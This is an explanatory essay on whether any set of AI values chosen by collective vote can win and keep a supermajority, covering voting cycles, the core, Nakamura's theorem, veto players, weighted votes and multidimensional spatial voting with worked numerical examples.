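# Can any choice of AI values win and keep a supermajority?

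## Choosing an AI's values by vote, and what counts as winning

Collective choice of an AI's values is the idea that a population, rather than a developer or a panel of experts, should decide what an AI system aims at and which principles constrain it. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. Theorists have known since the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form a cycle, in which more than half of a group prefers A to B, more than half prefers B to C, and more than half prefers C to A. In ordinary politics, a later election can correct a bad result. An AI powerful enough to fix the course of the world might allow no later election, so it matters whether any outcome could win a supermajority, such as two-thirds of everyone, against each of its rivals. A weaker standard is that no supermajority prefers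 any one alternative to the outcome. An outcome can meet this standard without coming close to meeting the stronger one.

### Why vote, and on what

AI companies already use the language of democracy. Daly (2026) points out in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 of "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that no one had voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants a citizens' assembly to decide how fast the most advanced AI develops. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and national governments.

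The philosophical case for a vote starts from disagreement. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of making an AI obey constraints from the normative problem of deciding what the constraints should be. Proof that a set of constraints was correct would justify imposing it, but no such proof is available, because reasonable people disagree about right and wrong and about whether a single right answer exists. Giving everyone affected a say is one way to justify constraints without that proof. This justification is needed most where an AI restricts what people can do. A shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces nobody while shoppers can switch to another assistant or buy meat in person, but it may coerce them once it becomes the only practical way to shop. By the same test, an AI that settled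 the future for everyone would leave nobody an alternative.

A weaker argument for voting is that it gives better answers. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough electorate almost surely picks the correct option if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Steingrüber and Baum observe that real voters almost never meet those conditions, though weaker versions of the theorem exist. The theorem also applies only when there is a correct answer, so it is little help to people who want a vote because they doubt that there is one. Two of Steingrüber and Baum's other objections apply directly to supermajorities. Every voting rule rests on normative assumptions that some voters may reject, so the rule itself needs justification. And whatever everyone can agree on may be too little to regulate a powerful system. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI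 should follow, adds that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms.

Developers who don't hold a vote still aggregate preferences, even if they never chose a rule for doing so. They train chatbots partly on human feedback. Annotators pick the better of two answers, and a model learns to predict their choices. When the annotators disagree, this training acts as a voting rule, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). In an idealised case, it ranks answers by Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival.

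The options on the ballot depend on the system. For a chatbot, they are sets of written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list more easily than the scattered judgments of annotators. Anthropic has already tried drafting such a list with public input. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that stakeholders negotiate standards for each role an AI plays, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of using a single set of preferences for humanity.

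For a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, the options are aims or procedures for finding them. One proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought further. At their broadest, the options are whole futures. Dickens (2026) argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that civil liberties would survive superintelligence only if its controllers allowed them. If so, even basic rights depend on the choice. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* claims it is feasible, though not necessarily likely, that an institution run by human-level AI could pursue its chosen values for at least millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set one up. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier question to the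 vote, which is whether to build a given system at all.

### Outcomes, profiles and thresholds

An *outcome* is any option on the ballot, either a state of the world or a set of AI values that would lead to it. Each voter ranks the outcomes, and a *profile* lists every voter's ranking. A *pairwise contest* counts how many voters prefer each of two outcomes, x and y. The *threshold*, q, is how many of the n voters an outcome needs to win, and supermajority rule sets it above half of n. Outcome x *beats* y if at least q voters strictly prefer x to y. Since q exceeds half of n, two outcomes can never beat each other. Sometimes neither beats the other, and this happens more often as q rises.

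A *cycle* is a chain of outcomes in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. The *core* is the set of outcomes that no other outcome beats. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2011) defines the core through coalitions. A coalition is *winning* if the rule lets it decide the outcome, and an outcome is in the core unless the members of some winning coalition all prefer the same alternative. A *supermajority winner* must meet a much stricter standard by beating every other outcome with the required supermajority. When only a simple majority is required, such an outcome is called a Condorcet winner.

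A rule must also cover contests in which neither side reaches the threshold. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, distinguishes two approaches. Theorists usually treat the outcomes as tied, while working institutions keep the *status quo* (whatever happens if no proposal reaches the threshold), which gives one outcome an advantage before anybody votes.

### Ninety voters and three outcomes

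Suppose that 90 people vote on three outcomes, and that their rankings divide them into three equal blocs.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 30 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 60 votes to 30, because the 30 voters who rank A first prefer A, and so do the 30 who rank C first and B last. B beats C by the same margin, because everyone except the voters who rank C first prefers B. C also beats A by 60 to 30, because everyone except the voters who rank A first prefers C.

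At a threshold of 60, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Every outcome loses to another, so the core is empty. If A is in force, 60 voters can replace it with C. A different group of 60 can then replace C with B, and a third group of 60 can bring back A. Everyone votes their true rankings throughout. Any two of these coalitions share 30 members, but no voter belongs to all three.

If the threshold rises by one vote, to 61, no outcome can get enough votes to beat another, so all three are in the core. If A is in force, it stays in force even though 60 of the 90 voters prefer C. No outcome wins at either threshold, because at 60 each one beats one rival but loses to the other, and at 61 none beats any rival.

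Sixty is exactly two-thirds of 90, so the result depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule requires at least two-thirds, voters can keep replacing one outcome with another forever, but if it requires more than two-thirds, they can't replace any of the three. The literature uses both conventions. For example, *Supermajority Politics* (Mahajan, Pongou and Tondji, 2021) requires more than a given share of the voters, while the definition above requires at least q.

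A well-known case from the United States Congress has the same structure. In the 1950s Representative Adam Clayton Powell repeatedly proposed to bar racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, most notably through an amendment to a bill for federal aid to education. By Miller's account, Northern Democrats ranked the amended bill first, the plain bill second and the status quo (no bill) last. Southern Democrats preferred the plain bill, then the status quo, then the amended bill. Republicans preferred the status quo, then the amended bill, then the plain bill. These are the three rankings in the table, with the amended bill as A, the plain bill as B and the status quo as C. No bloc had a majority, so the amended bill beat the plain bill, the plain bill beat the status quo, and the status quo beat the amended bill.

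Scholars dispute many supposed historical cycles, and Miller reports that there are very few clear examples, largely because elections and polls seldom record full rankings. If a large number of voters ranked the outcomes at random, there would be no Condorcet winner about 9 per cent of the time with three outcomes and about half the time with eleven. Real opinion is more structured, and Miller treats the random case as close to the worst case.

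Cycles are much harder to avoid when the outcomes divide something up. Suppose three equal groups share ten units, and each group cares only about its own share. A split of 4–4–2 beats 3–3–4, because two of the groups gain. For the same reason, 2–5–3 beats 4–4–2, and 3–3–4 beats 2–5–3. A vote on whole futures would partly be about who gets what, so it would contain such conflicts.

### Three standards for winning

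"Winning" can thus mean three things. An outcome is unbeaten if fewer than q voters prefer any given rival to it. It is a supermajority winner if, for each rival, at least q voters prefer it to that rival. It beats the status quo if at least q voters prefer it to what would happen otherwise, regardless of how it compares with the other outcomes.

Raising the threshold q makes it easier for an outcome to be unbeaten, because opponents need more votes to defeat it. The core can therefore grow as q rises, but never shrink. A supermajority winner, or an outcome that has to beat the status quo, needs the extra votes from its own supporters, so a higher threshold can only disqualify candidates.

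Some arithmetic shows how quickly the standards separate. Assume that voters are never indifferent. If fewer than q of them prefer y to x, then at least n − q + 1 prefer x to y, and that is all the support an unbeaten outcome is sure to have. For 90 voters the guaranteed minimums against any single rival are these:

| Threshold | Support for an unbeaten outcome | Support for a supermajority winner |
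|---|---|---|
| 46 | 45 | 46 |
| 60 | 31 | 60 |
| 61 | 30 | 61 |
| 81 | 10 | 81 |
| 90 | 1 | 90 |

At a bare majority, being in the core and being a supermajority winner are almost the same standard, and with an odd number of voters they are exactly the same. At unanimity they differ greatly. An outcome is then in the core if, for every rival, at least one voter prefers the outcome to that rival, even if it is a different voter each time, whereas a supermajority winner must be everybody's first choice. A supermajority winner is always the only member of the core, because it beats every other outcome, so if the core has two or more members, no supermajority winner exists.

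A core can contain many policies even when there are no cycles. Mahajan and colleagues study policies that have a natural order, such as left to right, and voters who like a policy less the further it lies from their favourite. Under simple majority, at most two of the voters' favourite policies are unbeaten. This maximum rises with the threshold. For 90 voters and a rule that requires more than two-thirds, their formula gives 32. They conclude that societies with the same voters and the same rule can end up with different policies. A policy's stability in such a society is weak evidence about which policy most people would choose.

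An outcome can be a supermajority winner without being anyone's first choice. If the 90-voter example also includes a compromise, D, that everyone ranks second, D beats each of A, B and C by 60 to 30. At a threshold of 60, D is a supermajority winner, although all 90 voters would prefer something else. Kumabe and Mihara define a stricter core that would exclude D, because it rules out any outcome with which a winning coalition is dissatisfied, even when the coalition's members want different replacements. They concede that this stricter core may lack strong support when the outcomes are complete states of society. The concession applies to AI futures, because voters who want different replacements for D have no single future to put in its place.

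The comparison with the status quo has a different weakness, which is that whoever writes the question can pick the winner. Suppose the example with A, B and C also includes an outcome S, which is in force at the start and which all 90 voters rank last. S might be a system whose values its developer set without consulting anyone. A, B and C would each beat S by 90 votes to none, which meets any threshold. A referendum that offered only A or S would therefore record unanimous support for A, even though 60 of the 90 voters prefer C to A.

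### What a claim of endorsement requires

Saying that a set of AI values has collective endorsement may mean that the choice will last because nobody can assemble the votes to replace it. An unbeaten set of values meets that standard as long as preferences and the options stay the same, but being unbeaten is weak evidence that people want those values. With a threshold of 61, for example, a developer could install A before any vote and then truthfully report that no supermajority preferred anything else.

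The claim that people want these values more than any others requires a supermajority winner and a complete list of rivals, since an outcome that beats three others may lose to a fourth that nobody proposed. Public drafting might produce a nearly complete list of chatbot principles, but it is hard to see how a list of possible futures could be nearly complete.

A more modest claim is that voters consent to a change, and a proposal only has to beat the status quo to support it. This is the natural standard for the decision that Bachmann and colleagues place first, whether to build the system. The organisers must still say what the status quo is, because people may vote differently when the alternative is "no system" than when it is "a system with the developer's values".

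On some accounts, legitimacy does not depend on preferences among outcomes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats it as a question of whether the governed public recognises a power as justified. A voter who ranks A last may accept A's authority because the vote was fair, and a voter who ranks A first may reject it because a company ran the vote. The argument from coercion that Steingrüber and Baum examine is another such account, in which having a say is what justifies power. Vote counts cannot settle claims of this kind. The 90-voter example also illustrates Steingrüber and Baum's objection about justifying the rule itself, because raising the threshold by one vote turns a system in which any outcome can be defeated into one in which none can.

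An outcome has a lasting mandate if it beats the status quo (consent) and no later vote overturns it (durability). With S in force and a threshold of 61, A, B and C all meet both conditions, so the mandate goes to whichever is voted on first.

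## The Nakamura number: how many options a voting rule can handle

In the 90-voter example, raising the threshold from 60 to 61 stopped the cycle. A threshold of 61 prevents cycles among three outcomes, but not among four. With a fourth outcome, E, blocs of 23, 23, 22 and 22 voters could rank the outcomes A–B–C–E, B–C–E–A, C–E–A–B and E–A–B–C. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats E and E beats A, each with at least 67 votes. A voting rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of outcomes at which a cycle is possible. It is named after Kenjiro Nakamura, a Japanese game theorist who published the theorem behind it in 1979.

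### Winning coalitions and the theorem

A *simple game* describes a voting rule by listing its winning coalitions, and all other coalitions lose. *Bounds for the Nakamura Number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) adds three conditions: the empty coalition loses, the whole electorate wins, and a winning coalition still wins when more voters join it. Under a threshold rule, the winning coalitions are those with at least q members. The definition also covers rules that treat voters unequally, for instance by giving some of them extra votes.

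The *Nakamura number* is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. With 90 voters and a threshold of 60, it is three, because any two winning coalitions overlap, but the three that produce the cycle among A, B and C have no member in common. At a threshold of 61, each winning coalition leaves out at most 29 voters. Three coalitions together leave out at most 87, so at least three voters belong to all three. With four coalitions, every voter can be left out of at least one, so the number is four.

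By Nakamura's theorem, a finite list of outcomes has a non-empty core for every possible profile exactly when it has fewer outcomes than the Nakamura number. A threshold of 61 out of 90 therefore guarantees a non-empty core with three outcomes, but not with four. *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) restates the theorem and gives a simpler proof.

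### Why the theorem holds

The proof has two halves, which Muto (1984), in *Stable Sets for Simple Games with Ordinal Preferences*, sets out as two short lemmas.

A finite list of outcomes always has an unbeaten outcome if it is shorter than the Nakamura number. To see why, suppose that every outcome on the list loses to some other. A path that keeps moving from one outcome to another that beats it must eventually return to an outcome it has already passed, because the list is finite. The first return closes a cycle of k steps, where k is at most the length of the list. For each step, there is a winning coalition whose members all prefer the new outcome to the old one. A voter who belonged to all k coalitions would prefer each outcome in the cycle to the one before it, which is impossible with a consistent ranking. The k coalitions therefore have no common member, so the Nakamura number is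 at most k and cannot exceed the length of the list.

The other half builds a cycle whenever the list is long enough. Take a smallest set of winning coalitions with no common member, and pick as many outcomes as there are coalitions. Arrange these outcomes in a loop and assign each link a different coalition, whose members must all prefer the link's first outcome to its second. Since the coalitions have no common member, every voter is outside at least one of them. Give each voter a ranking that follows the loop but starts just after the link of a coalition they are outside, so they oppose only that link. Each coalition's members then all support its link, which makes the loop a cycle. Put any spare outcomes at the bottom of everybody's ranking. Every outcome then loses to some outcome in the loop, so the core is empty.

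An example with five voters under simple majority shows this. Freixas and Kurz give three winning coalitions with no voter common to all three: voters 1 to 3, voters 3 to 5, and everyone except voter 3. Suppose the first coalition supports x over y, the second y over z, and the third z over x.

| Voters | Coalition they are outside | Link they oppose | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {3, 4, 5} | y over z | z, x, y |
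| 3 | {1, 2, 4, 5} | z over x | x, y, z |
| 4 and 5 | {1, 2, 3} | x over y | y, z, x |

Now x beats y by three votes to two, y beats z by three to two, and z beats x by four to one.

More consistent voters would not help, because everyone in this construction already has an ordinary ranking without ties. The restriction to finite lists matters. Kumabe and Mihara (2007), in *Computability of simple games*, consider an endless list on which everybody prefers each outcome to the one before it. Every outcome then loses to the next, even if the rule requires unanimity. Outcomes that vary continuously need another version of the theorem, in which the number of dimensions replaces the number of outcomes.

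### The formula for a threshold

Under a threshold rule, the smallest winning coalitions have q members and leave out n − q voters each. A set of k such coalitions has no common member if the groups they leave out cover the whole electorate, which requires k(n − q) to be at least n. That is also sufficient, because the electorate can then be divided into k groups of at most n − q voters, with each coalition leaving out a different group. The Nakamura number is therefore n/(n − q), rounded up. Freixas and Kurz trace the formula to several papers from the 1970s, the earliest being Ferejohn and Grether (1974), *On a class of rational social decision procedures*.

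For 100 voters it gives these values:

| Threshold | n/(n − q) | Nakamura number | Longest list that is always safe | Voters who can block any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 41 |
| 67 | 3.03 | 4 | 3 | 34 |
| 75 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 26 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 2 |

To design a vote for m options, the formula can be rearranged to give the threshold. The options are safe in every case only if q is more than (m − 1)/m of the voters. That means more than half for two options, two-thirds for three, and nine-tenths for ten. With four options and 100 voters, a threshold of 76 is enough, but 75 is not because it is exactly three-quarters.

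Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, imagine a designer who must set the threshold before knowing what voters want. The designer looks for the lowest threshold that guarantees a stable outcome, because a higher one protects the status quo more than necessary. In the table, raising the threshold from 67 to 75 makes no additional option safe, but it cuts the number of voters needed to block a change from 34 to 26. Pongou and Tondji quote Rousseau's advice that graver questions call for majorities closer to unanimity. The formula can also require a high threshold, but because there are many options rather than because the question is grave. Even a trivial question needs more than 95 per cent if it has twenty possible answers, while a simple majority is safe for any question with only two.

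When a voting rule has to handle a long list of options, small groups can block change. If a threshold is safe for m options, any group with one m-th of the voters can keep the status quo in place. With eight billion voters and a thousand options, eight million people would be enough. At the lowest safe threshold for five options, which is 81 votes out of 100, an unbeaten outcome is guaranteed only 20 votes, or one fifth, against any given rival. So a rule can guarantee that some outcome on a long list is unbeaten, but that outcome may have little support.

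The options need not all face the same threshold. Ishikawa and Nakamura report a theorem by Polishchuk for rules under which each outcome has its own threshold, the number of votes it needs to replace another. The core is non-empty for every profile exactly when the differences between n, the number of voters, and each outcome's threshold add up to less than n. Suppose 100 people choose among not building an AI system and building it with one of four sets of values. A uniform rule needs a threshold of 81. Alternatively, not building could need only 51 votes if each of the other four options needed 88. The total is then 49 + 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 97, so the core is never empty. An electorate that feared a mistaken launch more than a mistaken refusal might prefer the second rule, although it openly favours not building.

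Replacing pairwise contests with a method that scores all the outcomes at once does not remove the limit, as Packel (1980) shows in *Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules*. He considers any procedure that always selects at least one outcome and never selects an outcome if everybody prefers the same alternative to it. If the procedure must also reject an outcome whenever q voters prefer the same alternative, the list can have at most (n − 1)/(n − q) outcomes, rounded down, which is always one less than the Nakamura number. The Borda count, for example, always selects at least one outcome, but on a list longer than Packel's limit, there are profiles for which q voters prefer one particular rival to its winner.

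### Veto players

A *veto player* is a voter who belongs to every winning coalition, so nothing can change without that voter's agreement. If a rule has a veto player, every set of winning coalitions has a common member, and the Nakamura number is infinite by convention. The core is then non-empty for any finite list of options, because no option can beat the veto player's favourite.

Take the cycle among A, B and C again, with 90 voters and a threshold of 60. Suppose one of the 30 voters who rank A first is the AI's developer. A change now needs the developer's agreement as well as 60 votes. A still beats B, and B still beats C, because the developer is in both majorities. C no longer beats A, because the developer is not among the 60 voters who prefer C. The core now contains only A, so the rule produces a single stable option from a divided electorate, but that option is the developer's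 first choice. If the developer had ranked B first, the core would have contained only B.

Having several veto players makes the outcome depend less on any one player's preferences, but it makes the status quo harder to change. Each veto player can block any move away from their favourite option, so five veto players with different favourites create at least five stable outcomes. Under unanimity everyone is a veto player, and the result depends heavily on where the process starts.

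Without a veto player, the Nakamura number cannot exceed the number of voters, because for each voter some winning coalition leaves that voter out, and those coalitions have no common member. So, as Muto notes, only a veto player can guarantee a non-empty core when there are at least as many outcomes as voters. For example, a nine-person board without a veto player has no such guarantee when it chooses among nine options.

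Using different rules for different pairs of outcomes does not avoid this when there are many outcomes. Blair and Pollak (1982) studied rules that never produce cycles, however voters rank the outcomes. They assumed that a rule compares two outcomes only by how voters rank those two, and that it follows any unanimous preference. When there are more outcomes than voters, some voter must be able to veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions. As the number of outcomes grows, the share of pairs that voter can veto approaches 100 per cent.

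A rule that lets a small group decide has an even tighter limit. Kumabe and Mihara repeat Nakamura's lemma that, without a veto player, the Nakamura number is at most one more than the size of the smallest winning coalition. If any seven members of an assembly could set an AI's values by agreeing, the number would be at most eight, however large the assembly was.

This lemma matters for electorates that include all future generations, one of the cases Kumabe and Mihara have in mind when they study infinitely many voters. Consider a rule under which a coalition wins if it includes all but at most ten people. Nobody has a veto, yet the Nakamura number is infinite, because any finite set of winning coalitions leaves out only finitely many people. But no algorithm can apply this rule. Kumabe and Mihara prove that an algorithm can identify the winning coalitions only if some finite coalition wins,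 and here none does. When a finite coalition does win, the Nakamura number is finite by the lemma, unless someone has a veto. They also prove that a rule that an algorithm can apply cannot treat all of infinitely many voters alike, so an AI that consulted such an electorate by a computable procedure would have to favour some of its members.

*The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008) shows that a rule without veto players can have a Nakamura number above three only if it also leaves both sides losing in some divisions of the electorate. Suppose instead that every division has a winning side. Take a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left, and remove one member. The remainder loses, so everyone else, including the person removed, forms a winning coalition. This coalition and the original one share only that person. Since the person has no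 veto, some third winning coalition leaves them out, and the three coalitions have no common member. A rule that always picks a side and gives nobody a veto is therefore safe for at most two outcomes.

Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, argue that the common complaint that supermajority rules favor the status quo applies only to rules that keep it when neither side reaches the required supermajority. Rules that treat the outcomes alike avoid this complaint but often give no verdict.

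### Weighted votes

Votes often carry different weights, as when states vote in proportion to their populations or shareholders in proportion to their holdings. A coalition then wins if its members' weights add up to at least a quota, q. Let W be the total weight. Each winning coalition leaves out voters with a combined weight of at most W − q, so it takes at least W/(W − q) winning coalitions, rounded up, before no voter belongs to all of them. Freixas and Kurz prove that this extension of the threshold formula is a lower bound on the Nakamura number. Any list of options shorter than this bound is safe, so a designer who wants only a guarantee doesn't need the exact number.

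The true number can be higher because a voter's weight can't be split. One of Freixas and Kurz's examples has ten voters of weight 9, four of weight 2 and two of weight 1, with a quota of 90 out of 100. The lower bound is ten. To reach it, the voters would have to fit into ten groups weighing at most 10 each. Each voter of weight 9 needs a separate group and leaves room for only one more unit, so the voters of weight 2 need an eleventh group and the Nakamura number is 11. Freixas and Kurz connect this kind of calculation to the cutting-stock problem, in which a manufacturer cuts pieces of given lengths from as few standard rods as possible.

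They also give an upper bound. If the weights are whole numbers and the heaviest is h, the Nakamura number is at most W/(W − q − h + 1), rounded up, as long as the denominator is positive. In the example this bound is 50, so the two bounds can be far apart. They are close when no voter has much weight compared with W − q. Freixas and Kurz prove that if a designer replaces each voter with enough identical copies and keeps the quota at the same share of the total, the lower bound becomes exact. The ordinary formula is therefore a good approximation for a very large electorate with modest differences in weight.

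In smaller bodies, the lower bound calculated from nominal weights can be less than the actual Nakamura number. Suppose ten members have 9 votes each, ten have 7 each, and the quota is 140 out of 160. The lower bound is eight. But a coalition wins whenever at most two members are absent, whichever two they are, and loses otherwise. The rule is therefore the same as one that requires 18 of 20 equal votes, and its Nakamura number is ten.

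A high quota can also give some voters a veto that nobody intended. Any voter who weighs more than W − q has a veto, because the others cannot reach the quota without them. A guarantee for six options requires a quota of more than five-sixths. India and China each have a little over a sixth of the world's people, so if states voted in proportion to population, that quota would give each of them a veto.

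### A guarantee against the worst case

Nakamura's theorem covers every possible profile, including those that no real population has. If the list is at least as long as the Nakamura number, the core can be empty, but it doesn't have to be. For example, a hundred people who all rank a thousand outcomes in the same order have a supermajority winner at any threshold. In the less extreme 90-voter example, the compromise that everyone ranked second was a supermajority winner at a threshold of 60, even though the list had four outcomes and the Nakamura number was three.

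When the list of outcomes is only just long enough for the core to be empty, only highly specific profiles empty it. With 100 voters, ten outcomes and a threshold of 90, an empty core requires a cycle through all ten outcomes. At most 10 voters can oppose each of the cycle's ten links, which allows 100 objections in total, and each of the 100 voters must oppose at least one link. So, if nobody is indifferent, exactly ten voters must oppose each link, and all 100 must rank the outcomes in the same cyclic order, differing only in where they start. If a single voter swapped two neighbouring outcomes, some outcome would be unbeaten. Longer lists allow more variation. A cycle through 20 outcomes allows 200 objections, so each voter could oppose two links.

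Conflicts over shares can nevertheless produce exactly this profile. Suppose 100 voters form ten equal groups, which hold 0, 1, 2, up to 9 units of some resource, and each group cares only about its own holding. A proposal takes all 9 units from the richest group and gives one unit to each of the others. Ninety voters gain, so the proposal passes. Another group now has 9 units, and a proposal to redistribute them in the same way passes by the same margin. After ten such votes every group is back where it began, and each of the ten divisions has lost to another by 90 votes to 10.

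## Outcomes that vary in many dimensions

Nakamura's theorem applies to finite lists, but many choices about an AI's values are matters of degree. An AI can give more or less weight to individual freedom, to animals or to people not yet born, and each weight can take any value in a range. The *spatial model* of voting treats each outcome as a point, with one coordinate for each way outcomes can vary continuously. The number of coordinates is the *dimension*, d. Each voter has an *ideal point*, the outcome they like best. In the simplest version, called Euclidean, a voter prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to their ideal point. More general versions assume only that preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity means that if a voter prefers both a and b to a third outcome c, they also prefer every compromise between a and b to c.

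When options vary in only one dimension, simple majority rule can produce a winner that beats every other option, even if there are infinitely many. Suppose 91 people with different ideal points vote on how much weight an AI should give to animals. The 46th voter, counting from the lowest weight, has 45 people on each side. That voter's ideal point beats any higher weight, because the 46 people who want that much or less prefer it, and it beats any lower weight for the same reason. When options also vary in a second dimension, there is almost never one that beats all the others.

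### Balance under simple majority rule

Five voters must choose a point on a map by majority vote, and each prefers points closer to their own ideal point. One voter's ideal point is at the centre, and the others' are one mile north, south, east and west of it. Any move from the centre that pleases the northern voter displeases the southern one, and the same goes for east and west. At most two voters gain from any move, so no other point can beat the centre. But if the eastern voter's ideal point shifts a tenth of a mile north, a short step north and very slightly west pleases the northern, western and eastern voters. The centre then loses to that new point, and every other point on the map also loses to some alternative.

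Charles Plott published the general condition in 1967. With an odd number of voters, no two of whom share an ideal point, an outcome with room to move in every direction is unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended the condition to an electorate large enough to treat as a continuous distribution. The share of voters who want to move within any cone of directions must equal the share who want to move within the opposite cone. Slutsky (1979), in *Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting*, found the corresponding conditions for rules under which one side must outnumber the other by a fixed ratio.

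Such an exact balance is a coincidence. *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield 1983) showed that, with smooth preferences, the core is empty for almost all profiles in two or more dimensions if the number of voters is odd, and in three or more if it is even. An even number requires the extra dimension because a majority must then win by at least two votes. For example, if four voters' preferred outcomes are the corners of a rough square, the lines joining opposite corners cross at a point. No move from that point can benefit both voters on either line, so at most two of the four gain. If one corner shifts, the lines still cross, but at a different point. In three dimensions, the two lines usually don't meet.

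### What "any point can be reached" means

When every outcome would lose a majority vote to some other outcome, a series of majority votes can lead almost anywhere. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that such a series can connect any two points if voters prefer outcomes closer, in Euclidean distance, to their ideal. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached nearly the same conclusion from much weaker assumptions, requiring only that voters' preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. As Palfrey (2005) explains in *Richard Dummond McKelvey*, the proof is constructive, so it shows a chair who controls the agenda how to order the votes to reach a chosen outcome.

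Three voters are enough to show the recipe. Their ideal points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each two units from the centre, and the outcome starts at the centre. The chair draws a line through two of the ideal points and reflects the current outcome across it. The reflection is as far from those two voters as the current outcome is, so a point just short of it is slightly closer to both, and they vote for it. The chair then repeats this with a different pair. The table gives each voter's distance from the outcome, to one decimal place.

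| Stage | Voters in favour | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After the first vote | 2 and 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After the second vote | 1 and 3 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| After the third vote | 1 and 2 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

In each vote, two people gain slightly and the third loses heavily. After three votes, everyone is at least about twice as far from their ideal point as at the start, so all three would rather have stayed at the centre. More votes of this kind can move the outcome as far out as the chair likes. Once it is far enough out, the chair's real target beats it in a vote, wherever that target is.

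The theorem shows only that such a path exists. Groups may not follow it when nobody is steering, and some outcomes may be more likely than others. According to Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, the chair must know everybody's preferences and be free to propose any number of changes of any size, and voters must respond sincerely to even the tiniest improvement. McKelvey had recognised most of these limits.

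Feld and colleagues measure the chair's power with the *yolk*. On a two-dimensional map, a median line is one with no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If all the median lines meet at one point, the yolk shrinks to that point, and no other point beats it. Otherwise, the chair can use each vote to move the outcome at most 2r further from the yolk's centre, where r is the yolk's radius. In the triangle, r is 1, so two votes could in theory move the outcome 4 units from the centre, but they actually move it only about 3.5.

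Ordinary procedures limit the chair further. If the status quo must enter the voting last, the chair can gain at most 2r, however long the agenda. If the chair must announce the agenda in advance and voters look ahead, the maximum is 4r. A rule against large changes makes outward movement harder still. Feld and colleagues calculate that with a yolk of radius 1 and steps of at most 6 units, one vote can move an outcome from 10 units out to 10.6, but from 30 units out only to 30.2. But the chair can replace the status quo with any more central point in at most two votes. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of ideal points in most electorates, which would keep plausible outcomes near the middle.

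The chair also depends on voters who will support a change for a very small gain. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, study voters who keep the status quo unless a rival is clearly better. Suppose that each voter in the triangle supports a change only if it brings the outcome at least 14 per cent closer to their ideal point. To replace the centre, two voters would need a point within 1.72 units of both their ideal points. Those ideal points are 3.46 units apart, which is more than twice that distance, so no such point exists and the centre is stable.

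Some settings are also less prone to chaos than others. *The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2011) studies groups that vote on linked yes-or-no questions, where the order of the votes can affect the answers. When a group is ranking options, a slight inconsistency in majority opinion can make every answer depend on the order of the votes. This can't happen when the group is selecting a committee or allocating resources.

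Even a stable outcome may not last. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, argue that people often exaggerate the contrast between stability and instability, because losers can upset a stable outcome by adding alternatives, raising new dimensions or changing the rules. A mandate for an AI's values would face the same pressure as long as the losers could reopen the question.

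McKelvey's 1979 theorem covers rules under which every division of the electorate has a winning side. Supermajority rules don't guarantee a winning side, so the theorem doesn't show that a series of votes under them can lead from any outcome to any other, though it can. If a bloc of 30 people replaces each voter in the triangle, every step in the table passes with 60 votes out of 90. At a threshold of 61, none passes.

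### How high the threshold must be

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how high a threshold must be to rule out an empty core. The theorem assumes that the outcomes form a compact, convex set with d dimensions, which means that the set is bounded, includes its own boundary and contains every compromise between its members. It also assumes that every voter has continuous, convex preferences. An unbeaten outcome then exists for every possible profile exactly when q is more than d/(d + 1) of the voters. For 100 voters this gives:

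| Dimensions | Share the threshold must exceed | Lowest safe threshold | Nakamura number at that threshold | Voters who can block any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 51 | 3 | 50 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 67 | 4 | 34 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 76 | 5 | 25 |
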